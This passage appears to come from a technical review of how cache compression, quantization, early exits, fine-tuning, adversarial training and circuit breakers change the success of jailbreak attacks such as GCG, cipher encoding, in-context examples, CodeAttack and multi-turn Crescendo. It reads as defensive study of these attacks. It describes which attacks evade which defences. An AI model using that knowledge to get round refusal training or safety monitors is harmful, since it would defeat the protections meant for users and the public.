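Removing cached tokens changes the model's working state but not its weights, so the effect depends on the prompt. If the operator keeps 128 tokens, a short request may lose almost nothing, while a thousand-token template loses most of its entries. Two attacks on the same compressed model can therefore undergo different edits, whereas pruning or quantizing the weights makes the same change for every prompt.

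Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, compared three compression methods on four models of about 7 billion parameters each. SnapKV keeps the tokens that the end of the prompt attends to most and drops the rest. CAM also drops tokens, but merges their values into those of the tokens it keeps. KVQuant keeps every token and rounds the stored numbers.

The researchers used 50 harmful requests and four main attacks: GCG, ReNeLLM, a Caesar cipher and the in-context attack (ICA). ReNeLLM is a search-based attack in which a language model rewrites the request and embeds it in a scenario. The Caesar cipher encodes the request by replacing each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet. ICA is a human-written template that first shows the model examples of compliance with other harmful requests. GPT-4o mini scored the replies, and only those that scored 10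 out of 10 counted as successes.

The table gives the success rates at comparable levels of compression. For the cipher, SnapKV and CAM kept half the cache instead of a fixed number of tokens.

| Attack | Cache | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | full | 54% | 86% | not tested | not tested |
| GCG | SnapKV, 128 tokens | 32% | 80% | not tested | not tested |
| GCG | CAM, 128 tokens | 16% | 74% | not tested | not tested |
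| GCG | KVQuant, 4 bits | 36% | 68% | not tested | not tested |
| ReNeLLM | full | 27% | 82% | 90% | 78% |
| ReNeLLM | SnapKV, 128 tokens | 6% | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| ReNeLLM | CAM, 128 tokens | 6% | 40% | 72% | 78% |
| ReNeLLM | KVQuant, 4 bits | 18% | 78% | 88% | 0% |
| Caesar cipher | full | 42% | 82% | 54% | 92% |
| Caesar cipher | SnapKV, half | 50% | 70% | 32% | 78% |
| Caesar cipher | CAM, half | 4% | 14% | 40% | 78% |
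| Caesar cipher | KVQuant, 4 bits | 40% | 86% | 42% | 6% |
| ICA | full | 0% | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| ICA | SnapKV, 128 tokens | 0% | 50% | 84% | 2% |
| ICA | CAM, 128 tokens | 20% | 52% | 84% | 2% |
| ICA | CAM, 512 tokens | 34% | 72% | 84% | 2% |
| ICA | KVQuant, 4 bits | 0% | 50% | 84% | 2% |

With CAM at 128 tokens, the attack success rate against Llama 2 fell by 38 points under GCG and rose by 20 under ICA. These changes differ by 58 points, with an interval of about 38 to 78, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Shifting every refusal margin equally can't explain the difference, because it would move both rates in the same direction. Shrinking every margin can't explain it either, because that would move rates toward 50%, and GCG's rate fell from 54% to about 16%.

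The broader claim, that compression weakens optimized and encoded attacks but can strengthen human-designed ones, has less support. ICA became clearly more successful only with CAM, and only on Llama 2 and Vicuna, which share a similar architecture. SnapKV and KVQuant barely changed ICA's success rate. The other attacks did not always weaken. On Vicuna, ReNeLLM succeeded slightly more often when SnapKV kept 128 tokens than with the full cache, although its success rate fell to 32% when SnapKV kept only 32 tokens.

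Ma and colleagues report no results for harmful requests without an attack, so it is unclear whether any of the methods changes how often the model refuses them. The 27% success rate also looks doubtful, because it would mean that 13.5 of the 50 requests succeeded.

### Why the optimized and encoded attacks failed

Ma and colleagues propose two mechanisms, one of which they call malicious semantic eviction. A suffix or an elaborate scenario draws the model's attention away from the harmful words, which helps the attack get past refusal. But SnapKV evicts words that receive little attention, so it removes the harmful words from the cache. The model then lacks the information it needs to answer the harmful request, and the attack fails.

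Their evidence is an example of how a suffix shifts attention and a two-dimensional plot of Llama 2's activations. Harmful and harmless requests form separate groups in the plot with the full cache but mix under SnapKV. This is consistent with compression removing the harmful meaning, but it doesn't show that the removal caused the attacks to fail.

Eviction may not have caused all of the failures. KVQuant evicts nothing, yet it lowered GCG's success by 18 points on both Llama 2 and Vicuna. In the GCG case that Ma and colleagues describe in most detail, the model using SnapKV refused. If the harmful words had disappeared, it would more likely have given a vague or irrelevant reply. Such a reply would not count as resistance in the usual sense, since the model would have lost the request instead of rejecting it.

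The other proposed mechanism, gradient mismatch, applies only to attacks like GCG. The search minimises GCG's usual loss on the model with its full cache. But when the compressed model replies, the loss is

loss_comp = −log P(y | C(K, V))

where y is the agreeable opening that the attacker wants and C stands for the compression of the keys K and values V. In the example, the search reduced the full-cache loss from about 2.4 to 0.6, which would normally be enough for a successful attack, but the compressed model still refused.

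This is another form of the fitted-attack explanation. Ma and colleagues optimized the GCG suffixes on the model with its full cache and report no new search against the compressed one, so their GCG figures measure a transferred attack. They argue that a new search would struggle anyway, because the choice of which tokens to keep changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient, but they did not test this. In Belkhiter and colleagues' work on quantized Vicuna, a new search recovered some of the successes GCG had lost.

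With CAM, which merges cached tokens, the Caesar cipher attack's success rate fell from 42% to 4% on Llama 2 and from 82% to 14% on Vicuna. This drop can't be explained by prompts having been tuned to the uncompressed model, because encoding a request involves no search. The most likely explanation is that the compressed models were less able to decode the request, since decoding requires reading every letter correctly and merging makes tokens harder to tell apart. Asking the compressed models to decode harmless messages would have tested this.

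A loss of general ability may also explain the largest changes for Qwen2.5. With KVQuant at 4 bits, ReNeLLM's success rate fell from 78% to 0% and the cipher attack's from 92% to 6%. At 8 bits, both attacks worked about as well as with the full cache. Ma and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on a model's numerical stability, but they give no scores on harmless tasks for KVQuant, so it is unclear whether the 4-bit model resisted the attacks or could barely write a coherent reply.

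### Why merging helped the in-context attack

Ma and colleagues attribute the rise under ICA to a chain of effects in Llama 2. In the earliest layers, CAM merges the values of many tokens into a few, which then hold a mix of unrelated information. Attention in the early layers then concentrates on these tokens, while attention in deeper layers becomes more scattered than normal. Finally, the activations for harmful requests under ICA drift away from the refusal direction until they overlap with those for harmless prompts, and the model stops refusing.

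The best evidence comes from tests that applied merging only in selected layers. Merging in the first layer alone raised ICA's success rate from 0% to 6%, and merging in the first two raised it to 34%, equal to the highest rate with CAM in every layer. The damage therefore seems to start very early in the model.

Mistral showed neither the heavy merging nor the scattered attention, but it is a weak comparison because ICA already succeeded on it 80% of the time, which left little room for an increase. Qwen2.5 is more informative because ICA never succeeded on it with the full cache, and CAM raised the success rate to no more than 4%.

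CAM damaged more than refusal in Llama 2. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model's score fell from 20.2 to 0.9 on questions about a long document and from 31.3 to 2.0 on questions that draw on several documents. Llama 2 could evidently still write harmful answers, so lost ability doesn't explain the rise under ICA. But the model may have lost most of the information in its prompt, including the standing instructions at the start to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues had found that Llama 2 relies heavily on those instructions once its refusal direction is removed.

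Ma and colleagues' remedy, Safe-CAM, doesn't settle which of these happened. It makes each further merge less likely in a part of the model that has already merged many tokens:

P' = P / (1 + η·n)

where P is the original probability of merging, n the number of earlier merges and η a constant. Safe-CAM brought ICA back to 0% on Llama 2, but it also restored most of the lost ability, with the single-document score rising from 0.9 to 18.9. The same repair would have worked whether merging had damaged something specific to safety or the model's use of its prompt in general.

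A single refusal threshold could explain these results without separate routes. CAM could have weakened that threshold, which would help ICA. It could also have broken the GCG suffixes because they were fitted to the old model, and the cipher because the model could no longer decode it. Testing plain harmful requests and newly searched GCG suffixes on Llama 2 after CAM would help decide between the explanations. If CAM weakens refusal in general, the plain requests should succeed more often and GCG should recover. If GCG still failed after a thorough search, separate routes would become much more plausible.

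### Opposite results for evicting tokens

*AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) found that evicting tokens can make an optimized attack more successful. It tested AdvPrompter, in which a language model trained for the attack writes a fluent addition to the request, against Llama 3.1 8B compressed with FastKV, which passes only a quarter of the tokens to the later layers. Compression raised the attack's average success rate over ten runs from 44.0% to 50.6% when the attacker model was also Llama 3.1, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when it was a Mistral model.

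Ni and Lao's explanation, like malicious semantic eviction, starts from the observation that the attack's own text draws attention away from the harmful words, which the compression then evicts. But Ni and Lao expect the opposite outcome, that the model complies, because without those words later layers have too little evidence of harm to trigger a refusal.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies judged whether an attack succeeded. Ni and Lao counted a reply as a success if it lacked phrases typical of a refusal. Ma and colleagues rejected that measure because it produced many false positives when the cache was compressed. If eviction makes a model give vague answers that neither refuse nor help, the same change could appear as a loss of safety in Ni and Lao's study and as added robustness in Ma and colleagues'. The studies also used different models, attacks and compression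 methods.

The results of Ni and Lao's own defence complicate their account. The defence makes FastKV more likely to evict tokens whose keys resemble those of harmful prompts, which should leave the later layers with even less evidence of harm. Yet the success rate fell from 68% without the defence to 13% at moderate strength, then rose to 78% at very high strength. Evicting these tokens doesn't seem to have a consistent effect on refusal.

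According to Ni and Lao, an earlier defence called RobustKV deliberately evicts the tokens that receive the least attention, typically about 20% of the total, on the assumption that they include the harmful request. An attacker could try to keep the request in the cache by drawing more attention to it, but that would make the model more likely to detect it and refuse. The same work reportedly found that ordinary SnapKV barely changed GCG's success rate. That agrees with Ma and colleagues' result for Vicuna at 128 tokens, a fall from 86% to 80%, but not with the larger fall on Llama 2.

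### Models that stop at an early layer

Skipping layers removes much more of the computation. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of two 32-layer models, so that each could reply without running the remaining layers. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only the small modules at the exits. Unlike Ma and colleagues, they ran a new GCG search for each version of the model.

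On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 28% of HarmBench requests when the model used all its layers, but on only 4% at the earliest exit. On Llama 2 7B, the drop was much smaller, from 44% to 36%. The loss was also harder for GCG to reduce at early exits, particularly on Llama 3.

Lost ability could explain the result at Llama 3's earliest exit, where the model scored 31% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. That explanation is less convincing at layer 18, where the model scored 61%, almost the same as with all its layers. GCG's success rate at that layer was 12% on HarmBench and 0% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, compared with 28% on both for the full model. Other abilities had declined, however, with the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, falling from 79% to 58%. The study tested only GCG, so the lower success rates could reflect a weaker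 gradient search or a model that is less able to fulfil any harmful request, however it is worded.

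## Fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in a direction that depends on the training examples, so the same procedure can weaken refusal by accident or strengthen it on purpose. Quantization and pruning, by contrast, change the weights for reasons unrelated to refusal. Because the fine-tuning examples may resemble some attacks more than others, fine-tuning could also affect resistance to them unevenly.

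### Weakening refusal by accident

*Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2024) tested open models and fine-tuned versions published by other people, using the search-based attack TAP on 50 harmful requests. GPT-4o wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor whose prompt filter they recommend in the paper.

TAP succeeded on 62% of the 50 requests with Llama 3 8B. It succeeded on 100% with three of the four fine-tuned versions, but on only 68% with the fourth, a model for writing database queries. Its success rate rose from 64% with Llama 3.1 8B to 100% with both fine-tuned versions. With Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B, the rate was already 100% before fine-tuning, so it couldn't rise. The comparison between Llama 2 Chat (48%) and CodeLlama (60%) doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning a chat model, because CodeLlama's developers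 started from the version of Llama 2 without chat training.

Kumar and colleagues also quantized the three Llama chat models. At 2 bits, TAP's success rate rose to between 86% and 96%. At 8 bits, it fell from 64% to 38% on Llama 3.1 and from 62% to 44% on Llama 3, but rose from 48% to 60% on Llama 2. These changes are surprisingly large for 8-bit rounding, which barely changed the overall rates in Kaya's experiments. The quantized copies were in llama.cpp's file format, so a difference in prompt formatting or sampling could be partly responsible. Because TAP was the only attack, none of these results can show whether the effect depends on the kind of jailbreak.

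Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and stopped each run at the same training loss. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They then attacked every version with three gradient-optimized attacks, GCG, AutoPrompt and PEZ, allowing five attempts each.

| Training data | Examples | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ |
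|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| General instructions | 52,002 | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Law | 500 | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| Harmful answers, first set | 4,948 | 35.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| Harmful answers, second set | 4,994 | 56.3% | 70.0% | 58.8% |

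The results by topic imply a test set of 80 requests, so the largest increase from harmless data, 5 points under GCG, is only four requests and could easily be chance. Pandey and colleagues link ASR to features of the training text, such as the toxicity of its prompts. But their significance tests appear to treat 18 results as independent, although these come from only six datasets, each tested with three similar attacks.

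Training on harmful answers clearly raised the success of all three attacks, by similar amounts. The second set raised the log-odds of success by 2.1 under GCG, 2.2 under AutoPrompt and 1.7 under PEZ, roughly as a shared threshold would predict. But all three attacks use gradients, so this is a weak test of whether different kinds of attack respond alike. The effect varied more by topic. Under GCG, success rose from 38% to 88% on cybercrime requests, but only from 10% to 19% on requests for copyrighted text, perhaps because a model of this size can't recite most of the songs and books requested.

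More recent studies use several kinds of attack but still leave gaps. *ASCENT* (2026) re-runs TAP, PAP and two other automated attacks against each model fine-tuned on school mathematics, but none of the four uses gradients. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) re-runs PAIR against every fine-tuned model, but it tests GCG, which does use gradients, only by replaying suffixes made for the original model. If GCG did worse than PAIR, that could be because the old suffixes fit the fine-tuned model poorly.

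### Refusal training that helped GCG

Even training a model to refuse can make one attack more effective and another less effective. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, fine-tuned four chat models on ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In an augmented version, some training replies begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has started to comply.

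Each cell below gives the original model's ASR, followed by its ASR after refusal training and after augmented refusal training. CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task. In the last column, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply.

| Model | Handwritten templates | GCG | CodeAttack | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0 → 3.0 → 4.5 | 24 → 62 → 50 | 87.1 → 58.8 → 46.7 | 86.8 → 82.7 → 3.0 |
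| Llama 2 7B | 7.6 → 1.0 → 2.5 | 34 → 42 → 20 | 49.0 → 0.4 → 1.2 | 30.1 → 64.5 → 0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.8 → 17.7 → 10.1 | 82 → 78 → 40 | 86.5 → 77.5 → 92.5 | 95.8 → 91.0 → 0.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 10.6 → 3.5 → 2.5 | 46 → 40 → 2 | 89.6 → 73.9 → 73.9 | 17.5 → 10.0 → 0.2 |

On Llama 3, ordinary refusal training lowered the success rate of templates by 4 percentage points and raised that of GCG by 38. Xie and colleagues report using 100 GCG requests, but every GCG rate is an even percentage, which suggests 50. With 50 requests, the interval for GCG's rise would still run from about 20 to 56 points. Both rates started below 50% and they moved in opposite directions, so neither an equal shift nor a shrinkage of the refusal margins can explain the result. A poor fit between GCG and the new model is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have made GCG less successful.

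The rise may depend on the training data. Coalson and Hong (2026) also tested augmented refusal training on Llama 3 8B in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, and it lowered GCG's success rate from 17.5% to 8.5%. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the augmented training still left GCG's success rate at 50%, about twice the original rate.

The recovery examples had a more consistent effect. In all four models, GCG succeeded less often after training with them than after ordinary refusal training, which makes sense if GCG works by getting the model to agree at the start. CodeAttack showed no such pattern. On Mistral, the two attacks had almost the same success rate after ordinary refusal training, at 78% for GCG and 77.5% for CodeAttack. With recovery examples, GCG fell to 40% and CodeAttack rose to 92.5%. The starting rates were too close to explain this difference, which suggests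 that CodeAttack depends much less than GCG on getting the model to agree at the start.

### Continuous and mixed adversarial training

A more direct way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. R2D2, a method from Mazeika and colleagues, trains on GCG suffixes and takes more than 100 processor-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters. Continuous adversarial training avoids the slow search for tokens by perturbing the embeddings of a harmful request directly. If e(x) is the list of embeddings for request x and δ is a perturbation of limited size, the training solves

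min over θ of the average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, e(x) + δ) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights. The loss L is high when the model gives a harmful answer and low when it refuses. The inner step finds the most damaging perturbation, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it. A separate term in the training keeps the model useful on ordinary requests. Most of the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any actual text, so it is uncertain which real attacks the training covers.

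In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) try to extend that coverage. In half of the training batches, they rewrite the harmful request with one of PAP's 40 persuasion strategies, then perturb the embeddings of the rewritten request. In the other half, they perturb the embeddings of plain requests, as before.

The comparison of the methods used Zephyr 7B, a chat model that complied with 85% of plain harmful requests. The test had 40 requests from HarmBench, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points.

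| Attack | Original | Trained on GCG suffixes (R2D2) | Trained on persuasive rewrites only | Continuous training | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 85% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Handwritten templates | 100% | 45% | 57.5% | 5% | 5% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| GCG | 85% | 0% | 55% | 5% | 12.5% |
| PAP | 87.5% | 65% | 2.5% | 40% | 0% |
| TAP | 85% | 15% | 5% | 42.5% | 0% |
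| PAIR | 97.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 42.5% | 0% |

Continuous training stopped nearly all GCG, AutoDAN and template attacks, but PAP, TAP and PAIR still succeeded about 40% of the time. MixAT reduced the success rate of those three to zero, along with that of AutoDAN and plain requests. With MixAT, GCG still succeeded on five requests and template attacks on two.

The same comparison on Llama 3 8B is more informative because GCG and TAP both started at 47.5%. Continuous training cut GCG to 7.5% and left TAP unchanged. Training on persuasive rewrites alone cut TAP to 15%, while GCG was at 52.5%. Qwen2.5 14B showed the same pattern, with GCG at 5% and TAP at 62.5% after continuous training, and GCG at 67.5% and TAP at 27.5% after training on rewrites. On Qwen2.5 32B, training on rewrites barely reduced TAP and did not reduce GCG.

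One kind of training lowered only GCG's success rate and the other lowered only TAP's, which a common shift in refusal margins cannot explain. Refusals of harmless requests are further evidence against a common shift. Continuous training reduced Llama 3's compliance with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 98% to 48%. The model had become much more likely to refuse, yet TAP's success rate did not fall and PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%. All the attacks might still depend on crossing the same threshold, as in the theory of Chen and colleagues, but the training must have changed how far each attack can move the model toward it.

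Coalson and Hong found an even sharper contrast when they tested a Llama 2 7B model on 200 requests. After continuous training, GCG's success rate fell from 58% to 19.5%, while PAIR's rose from 11% to 31%. They ran both searches again on the trained model.

Continuous training made handwritten templates and the optimized attacks AutoDAN and GCG much less effective, but PAP, TAP and PAIR often still worked. This is probably because templates, AutoDAN and GCG surround the harmful request with other text but usually leave its wording intact, while PAP, TAP and PAIR rewrite it. Continuous training perturbs the original wording, so it may protect the model only against requests that stay fairly close to that wording.

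If so, the uneven results may reflect gaps in the training rather than separate weaknesses the model had from the start. Another experiment by Dékány and colleagues supports this. When they replaced 10% of the MixAT training samples with GCG attacks, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 22.5% to 2.5%, while the results for other attacks stayed within two requests of their earlier values. Training took several times as long.

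### Repeated runs, other requests and quantization

Attack success rates measured on 40 requests can vary widely between runs. Dékány and colleagues ran the attacks three times on the same Zephyr model with continuous training, and PAIR succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time. TAP's success rate ranged from 27.5% to 47.5%. The other two attacks varied less, with AutoDAN at 2.5% in every run and GCG between 5% and 7.5%.

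The main contrast also appears in a larger test of 240 requests. TAP and AutoDAN each succeeded on 87.5% of them against the original Zephyr. After continuous training, TAP succeeded on 38.3% and AutoDAN on 0.8%. With MixAT, TAP succeeded on 1.7% and PAIR on 4.5%. GCG was too slow to include.

The choice of requests affects the results more than Dékány and colleagues acknowledge. Against R2D2, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of the HarmBench requests but on 87.5% of a set of harmful requests from XSTest. Against the model with continuous training, it succeeded on 42.5% of the HarmBench requests and none of the XSTest requests. Dékány and colleagues describe the general trends on the two sets as similar, but the ranking of the two defences against PAIR reverses from one set to the other.

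Replaying old attacks would have hidden much of the unevenness. On a retrained copy of the continuous model, attacks made for the original Zephyr succeeded 7.5% of the time with TAP, 15% with PAIR and 2.5% with GCG. New searches raised these rates to 27.5% for TAP, 55% for PAIR and 12.5% for GCG. Against MixAT, new searches raised GCG's success rate from zero to 12.5%. Some of the apparent hardening against transferred attacks therefore arises only because those attacks were fitted to the original model.

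Dékány and colleagues also tested whether quantizing their models to 4 bits changes the models' resistance to jailbreaks. They had adversarially trained these models at full precision.

| Zephyr 7B version | Weights | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | full precision | 72.5% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Original | 4 bits | 87.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 85% |
| Continuous training | full precision | 52.5% | 52.5% | 75% | 25% |
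| Continuous training | 4 bits | 45% | 55% | 65% | 12.5% |
| MixAT | full precision | 10% | 10% | 12.5% | 5% |
| MixAT | 4 bits | 2.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 5% |

They conclude that quantization slightly improves robustness. The evidence is thin, since most of the differences amount to only one to five requests, and in the largest, for PAP on the original model, quantization reduced robustness. Quantization weakened GCG more than the other attacks in the model with continuous training, as it had in the compressed Vicuna, but not in the other two versions. Given the variation between repeated runs, these figures can't establish that quantization affects hardened models differently under different attacks.

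### Circuit breakers

Training on attacks protects best against the attacks it covers. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 to avoid this dependence by targeting the harmful answer instead of the prompt that elicits it. The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its activations, h_old, with those of the model in training, h_new:

loss on harmful text = max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))

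loss on harmless text = ‖h_new − h_old‖

The first loss pushes the activations behind a harmful answer away from their original direction until they are at least perpendicular to it. The second keeps everything else as it was. If a jailbreak gets the model to start a harmful answer, the model should then lose the internal state it needs to continue. It often produces gibberish instead of a refusal.

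If the method worked as intended, the kind of attack shouldn't matter. Xie and colleagues tested it on their four models using only single-turn attacks, so their results don't cover multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo. Each cell gives the ASR before and after training with circuit breakers.

| Model | Handwritten templates | GCG | CodeAttack | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0 → 0.5 | 24 → 0 | 87.1 → 45.7 | 86.8 → 0.6 |
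| Llama 2 7B | 7.6 → 2.0 | 34 → 24 | 49.0 → 42.1 | 30.1 → 5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.8 → 1.0 | 82 → 0 | 86.5 → 15.4 | 95.8 → 0.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 10.6 → 1.0 | 46 → 0 | 89.6 → 9.8 | 17.5 → 0.2 |

GCG's success rate fell to zero on three models. CodeAttack remained the most successful attack on all four, but its success rate also started high. On Llama 3, the log-odds of success fell by about 2.1 for CodeAttack and 2.7 for the templates, so the two drops were fairly similar.

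Llama 2 shows uneven protection more clearly. The log-odds of a successful attack fell by 2.0 when the attacker forced the opening of the answer, but by only 0.3 under CodeAttack. One possible reason is that CodeAttack elicits harmful content as code, which may produce activations unlike those of the harmful answers used in training. If so, circuit breakers also have a gap in their training coverage, but in the kinds of answers covered rather than the kinds of prompts.

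Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers cut Llama 3's score on a school-level mathematics test from 75.4% to 42.8%, and they suspect nonsense output as the cause. But they list exactly the same mathematics and MMLU scores for Mistral with circuit breakers, and those scores are close to the original Mistral's. The Llama 3 figures are probably a copying error, so they are poor evidence that lost ability explains the resistance.

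### Training several refusal directions

Coalson and Hong start from the finding that erasing one refusal direction can disable a model's refusals. They call such a model fail-open, because one failure lets harmful answers through, and try to build a fail-closed model that refuses in several independent ways. Their training has ten rounds. In each round, they find the direction that currently controls refusal and add it to a list. They then remove every direction on the list from the activations,

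h' = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. With these directions unavailable, they train the model to refuse harmful requests, so it has to learn another way of doing so. On harmless requests they leave the activations alone and penalise any departure from the original model's predictions.

The training data contained 5,000 plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR were then re-run against every version of each model. The other attacks, such as FlipAttack, don't adapt to the model. FlipAttack reorders the text of a request and asks the model to restore it.

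| Attack | Llama 3 8B, original | Continuous training | Fail-closed | Gemma 2 9B, original | Continuous training | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 17.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 40.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| PAIR | 18.5% | 15.5% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 23.0% | 3.0% |
| Handwritten templates | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 47.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| PAP | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
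| FlipAttack | 23.0% | 0% | 0.5% | 82.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |

Fail-closed training reduced the success rates of PAIR and GCG by similar amounts, whereas continuous training had little effect on PAIR. Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.6% with fail-closed training and 2.1% with latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations inside the model instead of embeddings. The difference is not quite statistically significant.

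These results are evidence that a model can resist attacks that weren't in its training data. They also suggest that GCG and PAIR have much in common, since training that used neither attack made the model resist both. Jailbreaks did have one indirect influence, because Coalson and Hong chose the final version of each model by its performance on a separate set of prompts that included every attack except GCG. But GCG's success rate fell as much as those of the other attacks, so the choice of version can't explain the whole effect.

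The attacks did affect the hardened Llama 3's internal activity differently. GCG weakened activity along each of the first five refusal directions by 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR weakened it along the first two by 53% to 58% and along the next three by 25% to 45%. This suggests that the attacks work through partly separate mechanisms, but the measurements come from attacks that had mostly stopped working. When Coalson and Hong erased all ten refusal directions, the model still refused 99% of plain harmful requests, so something else must also produce refusals, and it may be what stopped the attacks.

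Forcing the opening of the reply still succeeded in 83.5% to 87.5% of attempts against the fail-closed Llama 3, depending on how many words the attacker supplied, even though no attack in the table succeeded on more than 1.5% of requests. When Xie and colleagues gave the same base model augmented refusal training, the result was nearly the opposite, with forced openings succeeding 3% of the time and GCG 50%. Although GCG is designed to produce an agreeable opening, a defence against one of these attacks evidently need not work against the other. Fail-closed training may stop the model from writing the opening without teaching it to recover afterwards. Augmented training teaches it to recover from a fixed opening, but a GCG suffix stays in the prompt throughout the reply and may suppress the recovery.

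## Multi-turn attacks on edited models

The fine-tuning experiments did not cover multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo, and there is little evidence on how edited models respond to them. That evidence comes from a few studies, mostly of models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and part of it is based on only five conversations. Most of the edits tested were intended to make the model safer.

### Circuit breakers against a conversation

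In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red teamers to attack four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, including one with circuit breakers, through a chat window, using 240 HarmBench requests. On the three versions with public weights, the red teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated single-message attacks combined. More than nine in ten of their successful attacks took more than one turn. Li, Han and colleagues urge caution about the comparison because the human and automated attacks differed in more than the number of turns, and several people could try the same request.

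In July 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo conversations against Llama 3 8B and a version of it with circuit breakers, using ten harmful objectives and 20 conversations per objective for each model. Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the one with circuit breakers, a fall of about 0.4 in log-odds. When Xie and colleagues added circuit breakers to the same base model, the log-odds of success for CodeAttack, a single-message attack, fell by 2.1.

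If each objective had 20 conversations, its success rate would be a multiple of 5%. The reported rates aren't, so some conversations must be missing. The overall rates are consistent with 111 successes in 173 conversations without circuit breakers and 83 in 153 with them. With those counts, the interval for the change runs from about −21 to +1 points, so circuit breakers may not have reduced Crescendo's success. Even a 21-point fall would be less than half the CodeAttack effect in log-odds.

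The change in success rate also differed widely between objectives. The rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for a manual on making petrol bombs, but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for instructions on converting a firearm. The rise could easily be due to chance because it is based on so few conversations.

### How earlier turns change the representation of a reply

Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five successful conversations to find out why circuit breakers missed these attacks. They conducted the conversations by hand because the automatic judges' criteria for success did not always match their own. They also trained a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations, to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. They trained it on data from 4,800 single-turn exchanges, and it labelled more than 99% of tokens correctly in held-out examples.

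They then took the final, harmful reply of each conversation and kept its wording fixed while varying how many of the latest turns, k, the model could see:

harmful share(k) = reply tokens labelled harmful with k turns in view / all reply tokens

As k increased, this share tended to fall, usually most sharply between one turn and two, though the firearm conversation did not show that sharp drop. When the researchers replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share rose again. The probe therefore classified the same words as harmful after an explicit request but as mostly harmless after a gradual conversation.

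This would explain the weakness of circuit breakers, because the harmful answers in their training data all followed single prompts. If a conversation keeps a harmful answer in the harmless region, the model has learned not to interrupt that answer.

How a conversation is divided into turns seems to matter less than its text. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted a whole conversation into one user message, the probe's results barely changed, and the model generally still complied. Hiding the model's earlier replies raised the harmful share in some conversations but made little difference in others.

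The five conversations show that the representation of a harmful answer can depend on what came before it, and that this happens for several topics. Five are too few to show how often it happens, and because all five attacks succeeded, there is no failed one to help determine whether it causes the attack to succeed. The probe was also trained only on single exchanges and may have detected some other feature of long conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may not measure harmfulness.

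A control with harmless conversations is missing, and other work suggests that this matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that ordinary technical discussions and creative writing also produce little activity along the refusal direction. In their attack on Llama 3 8B, that activity fell from 2.35 for a direct request to 0.13 after the first turn and about zero by the third. Most of the drop therefore came before earlier turns could have a cumulative effect, probably because the first message already recast the request.

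*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a jailbreak detector based on a model's gradients. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.98 at separating human-written multi-turn jailbreaks from synthetic harmless conversations, but 0.76 when the harmless conversations were real. It rated successful Crescendo attacks as no more dangerous than harmless conversations. This supports the idea that internal warning signs can miss a gradual attack, but it also shows that a detector's score depends heavily on which harmless conversations researchers choose.

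### Steering toward refusal

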